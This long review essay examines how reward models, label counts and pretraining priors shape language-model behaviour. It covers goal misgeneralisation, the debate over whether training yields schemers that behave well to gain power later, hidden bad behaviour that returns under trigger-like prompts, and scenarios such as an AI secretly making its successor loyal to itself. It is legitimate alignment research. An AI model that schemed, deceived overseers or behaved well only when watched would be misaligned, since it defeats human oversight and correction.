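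The reward itself may be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a learned reward model as an approximation with errors that the model being trained can exploit. If the reward model overrates flattery by 4.6β, flattery can rise from 1% of replies to half. Raters also don't share a single set of preferences for the reward model to approximate. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

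The formula's most important omission is that it can't predict what happens on prompts that never appear in training, because it treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one spreads to others. Foster and colleagues' simplified models show how this can happen. Each response has a list of features, and a reward for one response also raises the probability of others with similar features. In a language model, the features come mostly from pretraining. The prior therefore sets the model's starting odds and also affects which new situations it treats like the ones the raters saw.

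### Labels that fit more than one goal

The raters' comparisons could not settle which language to use for the French speaker's cover letter, because two different rules fitted all of them. Bayes' rule shows how the labels bear on such a choice:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the labels under A/probability of the labels under B)

If both goals predict every label equally well, the last term is 1 and the odds stay the same, no matter how many labels there are. The counting model obscures this because it assumes that every label helps distinguish between the goals.

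With fewer labels, more pairs of goals can't be told apart. Suppose two goals disagree in a fraction d of cases and raters label n randomly chosen cases. The chance that the goals agree on all n cases is (1 − d)ⁿ. If they disagree in 1% of cases, this chance is 61% with 50 labels and almost zero with 1,000. If they disagree in 0.1% of cases, it is 95% with 50 labels and still 37% with 1,000. If the goals differ only in situations that the raters never see, extra labels don't help.

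In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

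Plenty of correct reward was not enough to make the agent pursue the coin reliably. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, yet it reached a moved coin less than four percentage points more often than a baseline agent. Varying the coin's position during training helped more. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

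In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the prior, in this case the network and the way it learned. A different learning method can change such a preference. The 2023 replication also tested an algorithm that kept learning in the new levels without receiving any reward there, and the agent it trained went for the coin.

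An agent can still follow a proxy despite some contrary evidence if the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained in a maze with cheese in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, which made "go to the corner" slightly wrong. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

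### Is the pretrained prior benign?

The CoinRun agent started with random weights, so it had no concept of coins or of what people want. A language model has already been trained on human text when post-training begins. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* that this pretraining plausibly gives models human-like concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early on. Optimists add that these concepts will also be the ones that guide the model's behaviour.

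Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, the best-known defenders of this view, wrote the 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It disputes the idea that training will probably produce schemers, models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that far more goals would give a model a reason to scheme than would make it good, so more of the models that fit the training are schemers. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would rule out learning arithmetic. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems, even though nearly every function that fits those examples gets the other problems wrong.

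This is a good reply to anyone who gives every compatible goal the same probability, but it doesn't show that the prior favours good goals. The CoinRun agent also learned a real pattern and applied it competently in new levels, but it was the wrong pattern. Researchers can also test an addition network on problems it hasn't seen, whereas a model's motive may not affect its behaviour until the stakes are high.

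Pope argues that the prior is favourable because human values are easy to learn. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2023), objected in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that a model can know what people want without caring about it. Pope replied in the comments that this missed the point, because human values are also easy to connect to decision-making, so a model should become aligned before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that pretraining teaches models what is good and bad and that a little further training pushes them towards the good. *Alignment By Default*, an early statement of a similar idea, gave it only about a 10% chance of working.

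In the counting model, the optimists' account corresponds to a strong prior that is already nearly right. A few labels are enough because little remains to be learned, and a few bad labels should do little harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to drift back to their pretrained behaviour, which would help or hurt depending on whether that behaviour is good. On this account, raters have less influence than the success of post-training suggests, and the writers of the pretraining text have more.

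Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, accepts much of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he judges most current models to be pretty well aligned and puts the chance that pretraining alone will cause catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%. He worries about what reinforcement learning selects from the prior. The model doesn't normally know what the reward is, so training is "searching blindly through the prior until it finds something that works". *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers three kinds of model that could all earn high reward: one that wants reward for its own sake, one with a collection of habits for different situations, and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that these models could act in radically different ways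 after release.

Training could favor a different motive in a more capable model. Hubinger argues that a weak model plays a cunning, misaligned character badly, so training selects against that character. A stronger model could play it well enough to earn full reward. A low prior probability gives limited protection against this. If the reward formula is applied loosely to characters instead of responses, a character with a prior probability of 0.1% needs a reward advantage of only 6.9β to reach 50%.

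Hubinger worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which reward gathering resources and influence. Enough such training could produce a model that pursues long-term goals of its own instead of playing a character from the training text. One optimist replied in a comment on the essay that escaping the "benign prior" would take more selection than training is ever likely to apply. Both expect the prior to matter, but they disagree about how strong it is compared with future reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which describes assistants as characters learned in pretraining, leaves open whether longer and more intensive post-training will make models less like those characters.

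In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes finds many of Pope and Belrose's optimistic claims plausible for systems trained like today's language models, though he finds some pessimistic accounts plausible too. But the optimistic argument depends on the prior a system gets from learning to imitate human text. A system that learned mainly by reinforcement, without first learning to imitate text, would lack that prior.

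### Evidence that would favour one view

A model with good values and a model that behaves well for strategic reasons would both behave well in ordinary use, so such behaviour favours neither side. The two can be told apart in cases where their motives call for different actions and no label has covered the difference. The optimists' view would gain support if models post-trained on a few narrow kinds of example still behaved well in these cases, and continued to do so as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. Another test is to reverse the labels: if the prior is strong and benign, it should take many more examples to make a model behave badly than to make it behave well.

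Hubinger's view would gain support if models with nearly identical training records behaved very differently in new situations, or if good behaviour depended on signs that someone was testing the model. Zershaaneh Qureshi's 2026 summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a similar result. Evans trained models on harmful examples and then tried to correct them, for instance by adding good data. The models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the bad behaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the original training. The experiment shows that corrective labels can leave an unwanted tendency in place, but not that normal training creates one, since Evans put it there deliberately. Evans also guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in models comes from human-like characters rather than an alien agent underneath, which is closer to the optimists' view.

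In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. People can still check most of what a model does and add labels where they find mistakes. Once they can't tell a good answer from a bad one, they also can't supply the labels that would separate one motive from another.

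## Experiments that vary the amount of feedback

A researcher can test how much feedback a model needs by training copies of the same base model on different amounts of feedback. Several such experiments got good results with a thousand examples or fewer. Others compared useful feedback with useless feedback, which better shows how much the feedback itself contributed.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-65B on 1,000 prompts with good responses. They used no reinforcement learning or comparisons between responses. They took 750 examples from online forums and how-to guides, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers then compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's reply to be at least as good as that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had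 trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4.

LIMA also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which starts from the same base model but trains on 52,000 examples. The two training sets differ in quality as well as quantity, because another model wrote Alpaca's examples. To test quantity alone, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA on increasingly large sets of forum answers. ChatGPT graded the fine-tuned models' replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the grades stayed flat even when the training set grew 16-fold. Filtering the forum answers for quality while keeping their number at 2,000 raised the grade by 0.5 points.

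Zhou and colleagues built LIMA to test the superficial alignment hypothesis and took these results as strong support for it. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) still call the hypothesis a dominant view in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. But a small dataset can have a large effect. LIMA's training examples contained no extended conversations, and in test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then trained the model again with 30 added dialogues, which made up only 3% of the examples, and it failed on 1 of 46 turns. The model could probably hold a conversation already, but without those examples it often failed to.

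The figure of 1,000 also understates how much human judgement went into LIMA. The 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, each had a score of at least 10, so the sites' users had cast at least 4,000 votes on them. The researchers didn't have to pay for these votes, which helped determine what the model would imitate.

Thirteen of the examples showed the model refusing all or part of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

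### Tasks where more examples keep helping

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the hypothesis by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and testing them on mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several facts. Performance kept improving, roughly as a power law in the number of examples. In mathematics, a handful of examples taught the models the style of a good answer, but their accuracy still had plenty of room to improve.

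Both results can be right because they measure different things. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 worked solutions sets out its steps neatly and gets 40% of the answers right, while one trained on 50,000 is just as neat and gets 60% right. A judge who mostly notices tone and layout would rate them about the same, but checking their answers against a key would show the difference. LIMA's flat curve came from one AI judge's helpfulness grades, so it is weak evidence of how many examples a difficult skill needs.

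Two projects in 2025 got large gains in mathematics from about a thousand examples. Both fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. *LIMO* (Ye et al.) used 817 problems with long worked solutions and reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1%. *s1* (Muennighoff et al.) used 1,000 problems and reported a rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, or to 56.7% when it also made the model reason for longer. The two starting scores differ by ten points for the same model, which shows how noisy a 30-question test can be.

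The s1 team picked its problems from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, while training on a random thousand gave only 36.7%, so careful selection made up for most of the missing data. Neither project shows that a thousand pieces of human feedback are enough, because other AI models supplied the long solutions and the Qwen model had already trained on a lot of mathematics.

### From one problem to random rewards

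*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) applied RLVR to only one maths problem. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 points after training on a full set of problems with correct answers.

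Choosing the one problem took more feedback than the method's name suggests. According to *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), researchers in the original study looked for a problem on which the model's success rate had varied a lot during training, which normally requires a preliminary run on many problems. The model may also have needed very little teaching, since putting the chosen example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4% in the original study, although training on the example worked better.

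Shao and colleagues then weakened the reward until it contained no information about the right answer. They kept the model, training method and other settings the same, and the model's starting score was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
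| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding correct answers produced a gain of 29.1 points, 7.7 more than rewarding answers by coin toss, so the correct answers should not be credited with the whole gain. The single-problem run beat the coin toss by only 4.6 points.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with informative rewards, but random or incorrect rewards generally left it no better or made it worse. Training on a single problem also failed to help most models outside the Qwen family.

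### How a coin toss can raise a score

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues used, measures rewards against the average for each problem, so it penalises attempts that get no reward. If most of the model's answers are already right and rewards are random, most of both the rewarded and the penalised answers will be right. The effects should then cancel, so the high share of right answers probably doesn't explain why random rewards work.

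Shao and colleagues argue that the effects of random rewards don't quite cancel because of clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move a token's probability using one batch of attempts. If the limit is 20%, a token that started at 50% has a range of 40% to 60%. Above 60%, further rewards have no effect but penalties can still lower the probability, and below 40% the reverse is true. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at 85%. Its upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping can block penalties for that token but never rewards. Over many updates, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

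Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, even though the model could not run the code and had to guess the output. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the rest. Random rewards strengthened this useful habit, eventually raising the share of answers with code to about 95%. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

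When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. The first version of their paper did not settle the exact mechanism, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that explanation and attributes the gains to the model's existing accuracy, because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

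The low starting score also made the gains look more impressive. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher with a prompt of meaningless placeholder text than with Alibaba's default prompt. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the model did much better without the chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results and found discrepancies.

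### Contamination, and what it leaves unexplained

Qwen had probably also seen the MATH-500 test problems during training. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains from random rewards to layers that switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

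For a clean test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen until it surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverting the correct reward quickly ruined performance. The correct reward gave partial credit for near misses, so it was more informative than an ordinary right-or-wrong mark. Even so, the outcome here depended on the labels, which had seemed almost irrelevant on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

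The contamination makes MATH-500 a poor measure of how much mathematics Qwen learned from random rewards, but it doesn't explain every gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated word problems and saved copies of OLMo-2 from different points in its training. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average, from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. After 5 billion more tokens of midtraining, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points.

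That average depended heavily on luck. Most of the gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from midtraining, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies had an average gain of more than 10 points. A developer could not rely on random rewards as a training method, but the results show that large gains are possible without memorised test answers or any information about which answers are right.

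To check that the model itself made the difference, Mao and colleagues gave two of the copies the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the midtraining copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the one from the end of pretraining gained 2.9. They also replaced the questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs still went from 20.5% to 68.5% when the instruction to solve a maths problem was kept, but no run exceeded 23% when it was removed. Nobody could pick out the best run without an answer key. People still influenced the result through the instruction they wrote, even though the rewards contained no information.

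The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that training can strengthen useful habits a model already has, even when the reward contains no information about them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports the related finding that RLVR in general improves behaviour by changing which outputs the model is likely to produce, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same.

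### Choosing what to ask people

Developers can also use less feedback if they ask more useful questions. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on choices between pairs of replies. For each prompt, the model writes 16 replies. The reward model has 100 small networks attached, each of which estimates the probability that a rater would prefer one reply to another. The algorithm then gives the rater the pair on which these estimates vary most.

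If the estimates for a pair are 10%, 50% and 90%, the answer will show which networks were closer. If they are all 50%, every network rates the two responses as equally likely to be preferred, and the answer would do little to improve the networks. In one example, the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral".

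This method matched ordinary training on 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. Better questions explain only part of the reduction. In Asghari and colleagues' version of ordinary training, all the choices are on replies from the original model. The new method updates the model after every 64 prompts, so the choices are on replies that the current model would give. It also adds a small positive amount to each training signal, which prevents the collapse seen in earlier methods of this kind.

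Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow. They fitted the following curve to each method's win rate against the original model:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted to the results. Extending the curves suggests that training on a million well-chosen choices would work as well as training on a billion ordinary ones. But this is a guess, because the experiment used only 200,000 choices and nobody has tested whether the curve for ordinary training holds at 5,000 times that number.

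The experiment also used a reward model in place of human raters. The reward model was built on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from real human choices. The same model also evaluated the results. The tenfold reduction in feedback therefore shows how quickly Gemma can learn preferences from a single, fairly consistent source. Real raters disagree with one another, so the reduction might be smaller with them.

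*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reduces human labelling by asking people only about the cases that an AI probably got wrong. A language model first labels every pair of replies, and a reward model learns from those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the chosen reply than the rejected one. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern, but a small or negative gap suggests a mistake, so people check pairs from that end of the ranking. Where the gap is extremely negative, the system reverses the label without asking anyone. It then retrains the reward model on the corrected labels and repeats the process.

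This method matched full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work on two public datasets, one of helpful and harmless replies and one of summaries. It is good at finding exceptions to the language model's usual judgement, but it could miss a mistake in that judgement. If the language model always preferred longer replies, the reward model would learn to prefer them too, and those labels would look reliable. People therefore check a sample of the pairs that look most reliable, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. This might catch a serious disagreement but could easily miss a subtle one.

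### Fewer labels or less influence

A model that needs fewer labels may be influenced by them just as much. If Asghari and colleagues' simulated raters had preferred curt replies, their 20,000 choices would presumably have made Gemma curt. In the coin-toss experiment on MATH-500, by contrast, most of the gain didn't depend on the labels.

The experiments that compared correct rewards with random or wrong ones can tell these two situations apart because they change only what the feedback rewards. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control. A study of human preferences could do something similar by training three copies of a model: the first on the raters' real choices, the second on the same choices shuffled so that they no longer match the replies, and the third on the opposite choices. Any improvement in the second copy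 would come from the prior and the training procedure, and the difference between the first and third would show how far the raters could steer the model.

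## Experiments that vary the prior

Researchers can measure how much a model's prior matters by holding the feedback fixed and changing what the model learned beforehand. The most direct way is to pretrain several versions of a model on different text and then give them all the same post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* used small models, which cost only about $35,000 each to train.

### Pretraining on documents about AI

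Tice and colleagues tested whether models learn to behave the way their training text describes AI behaving. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed most mentions of AI. They trained other models on ordinary text plus documents that AI models had written for the experiment as news reports, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. Each document described an AI in a high-stakes situation, and the AI always behaved well in the documents for some models and always behaved badly in the documents for others. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens when the researchers added them throughout training.

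The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action in the main set of 2,671 scenarios. For the right-hand column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

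| Training text | Base model | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Mentions of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI added after midtraining | 1% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI added in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
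| Badly behaved AI added after midtraining | 74% | 43% |

Post-training used 2.15 million example conversations and more than 250,000 comparisons. It lowered the ordinary model's rate by 11 points, but the model whose pretraining text included material about well-behaved AI throughout still ended up 25 points below the ordinary model. In this experiment, changing about 1% of the pretraining text made more than twice as much difference as all of the post-training.

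The comparison favours pretraining, though. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training data mostly concern misuse, such as toxic text and dangerous instructions, while the scenarios concern deception and seeking power. Examples on those subjects might have closed much of the gap. Ordinary pretraining also doesn't necessarily make a model choose the misaligned action 34% of the time. OLMo-2 7B, a model of similar size whose training did not include these documents, chose it only 8% of the time with the same prompt.

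The model that read documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining started at 51% but finished at 21%, well below the ordinary model's 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But models that read such documents only near the end of training finished at 42% and 43%, and nobody has explained why the timing reverses the effect. With only one training run per version, some of the difference could be chance. The prior clearly affected the result, but a developer could not have predicted the direction from the content of the documents.

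The researchers asked every two-option question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked option A would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model was the most likely to choose by position, so its 45% may partly reflect confusion rather than a leaning towards misconduct. The extra documents may have taught the other models which considerations matter in such questions, as well as which answer to give.

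The match between the documents and the questions probably helped too. The researchers had an average of about 2,800 documents about well-behaved AI for each scenario in the main set. The base model's rate also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 scenarios for which they had written no documents, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Those scenarios covered similar risks, though. Fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, helped much less. Picking the better of two actions in a short scenario is also much easier than behaving well through a long task, which these models were too weak to attempt.

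### Whether the timing matters

Adding documents about well-behaved AI after midtraining worked as well as adding them throughout, and used about a tenth as many tokens. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. But in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that some values have to be introduced earlier.

The researchers wrote a constitution, a statement of the values an assistant should have. A separate AI model then added short first-person comments to about 10% of the pretraining documents, each applying the constitution to the text before it. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data. The researchers trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the comments throughout pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, and another on the same comments only in midtraining. Both models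 then went through SFT on the same 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant's replies also expressed the constitution.

The model that had read the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely. It also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, where it gave most weight to truthfulness and justice. The model with late comments and the models that had read none gave most weight to learning and creativity, and they chose risky actions about equally often. On these dilemmas, early comments beat late ones by about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points in the larger one. Late comments were enough to make the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

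These findings are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues if late training is good at teaching behaviour close to the examples and early training is better at extending it to unfamiliar situations. The benefits of the early comments also depended on post-training, and they shrank when Minder and colleagues replaced the SFT replies with the original replies from public datasets. The model had learned the values, but the original replies did less to connect them with its role as an assistant.

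Even models that behave alike after SFT can respond differently to the same feedback. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters and trained six copies on 500 million more tokens each. One copy was trained on web text, another on safety text (harmful requests, unsafe draft replies and criticism of those drafts), and the rest on other kinds of text, such as mathematics. After identical SFT, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

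The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The comparisons rewarded helpfulness, and as a side effect the models refused fewer harmful requests. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. The gap was wider after reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text copy's by 6.1.

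A developer who tested these copies after SFT would have had no reason to choose between them. The protection was crude, since the safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests. It depended on the safety text coming last, and it was weaker when more training came before it. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss by about 9 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, by 3 points after 504 billion and by about half a point after 4 trillion. A frontier developer would presumably need far more than 500 million tokens to get the same protection.

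### Reward models with different starting points

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on raters' comparisons, so the reward model has a prior of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured this prior in ten leading reward models, all built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

They gave each reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then checked how highly it ranked two sets of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The researchers used 54 versions of the prompt, half of which asked for the worst thing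 instead of the greatest.

For the positive prompts, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens for a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words, and those for a Llama reward model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same comparisons. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom".

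Christian and colleagues found that the difference was already present before reward-model training, in the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to the same words. They don't identify which pretraining text caused it.

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, using the same data and settings for both, to find out how many comparisons would remove the difference. With one set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. When they trained on samples of different sizes from another set, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. They also trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen, which leans even further towards communion than Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with either the Gemma or Llama reward models.

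A large gap also remained in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method was designed to preserve some of the starting model's abilities, and may also have preserved that model's values. So no fixed number of comparisons removes a reward model's prior. Most comparisons probably provide little evidence about this difference.

An inherited bias can affect the final model twice. If a developer uses Llama both as the base model and as the starting point for the reward model, the base model already favours agency words and the reward model then gives them higher scores. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model can't correct this, because the base model has the same bias. One-word answers are a narrow test, though, and Christian and colleagues did not measure the effect in long conversations.

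### How SFT sets a model's opinions

Researchers can also vary the prior by changing an earlier stage of post-training instead of pretraining. The results then show how well tendencies from SFT, rather than from pretraining, survive later feedback. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the opinions that Llama and Qwen models expressed during SFT and then preference optimisation. At regular points, the researchers asked the models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 subjects. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

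SFT changed the answers quickly. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of AI-written examples of general tasks, made its answers more supportive instead. In both cases the model picked up the tone of its examples, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither collection was meant to teach political opinions.

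Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model), DPO, and SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO). They report that the models' opinions hardly changed. Most of their results support this, but SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 27 points.

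The effect was usually small because, in most pairs, the preferred and rejected replies expressed similar opinions and differed in length, tone or style. If a rater picks the better organised of two neutral answers about immigration, the model can't learn from that choice whether to support or oppose immigration.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a new dataset that paired a supportive reply with an opposed reply for each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supportive reply always won, and in the other it always lost. DPO now changed the model substantially, raising the probability of a supportive answer about immigration by 53 points when the supportive reply won. When the opposed reply won, the model moved only part of the way towards opposed answers, because SFT had made them rare. SimPO produced a smaller change of 15 points in the supportive direction,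 and PPO produced almost none.

PPO's result shows that clear feedback is not always enough. PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and Bhatia and colleagues found that weakening this penalty allowed larger changes.

Some evidence suggests that SFT matters this much in frontier models too. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT, and compared them with the released models. The results were very similar on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, and on a sample of real users' prompts. The team had not expected this and warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. Since every version had both pretraining and SFT, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

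### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Bhatia and colleagues compared a few training sets with very different contents. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the contents in small steps. They built eleven training sets from survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. One group's share of the answers ran from 0% to 100% across the sets, in steps of ten points. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order.

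On questions that the training had covered in different words, the models generally favoured the larger group more than their training data did, even when the data contained no instruction to favour a majority. Reasoning before answering reduced the exaggeration but did not remove the preference. On questions that the training had not covered, the models also favoured the larger group, but less strongly.

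In the more important experiment on the influence of a prior, Liu and colleagues tried to undo these preferences. They started with eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0% to 99%, and trained each copy further on every mixture. After a second round of SFT, the starting point hardly mattered. Every copy reached an even balance when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO preserved much more of the old preference, and training on a balanced set of comparisons left the copies close to where they had started.

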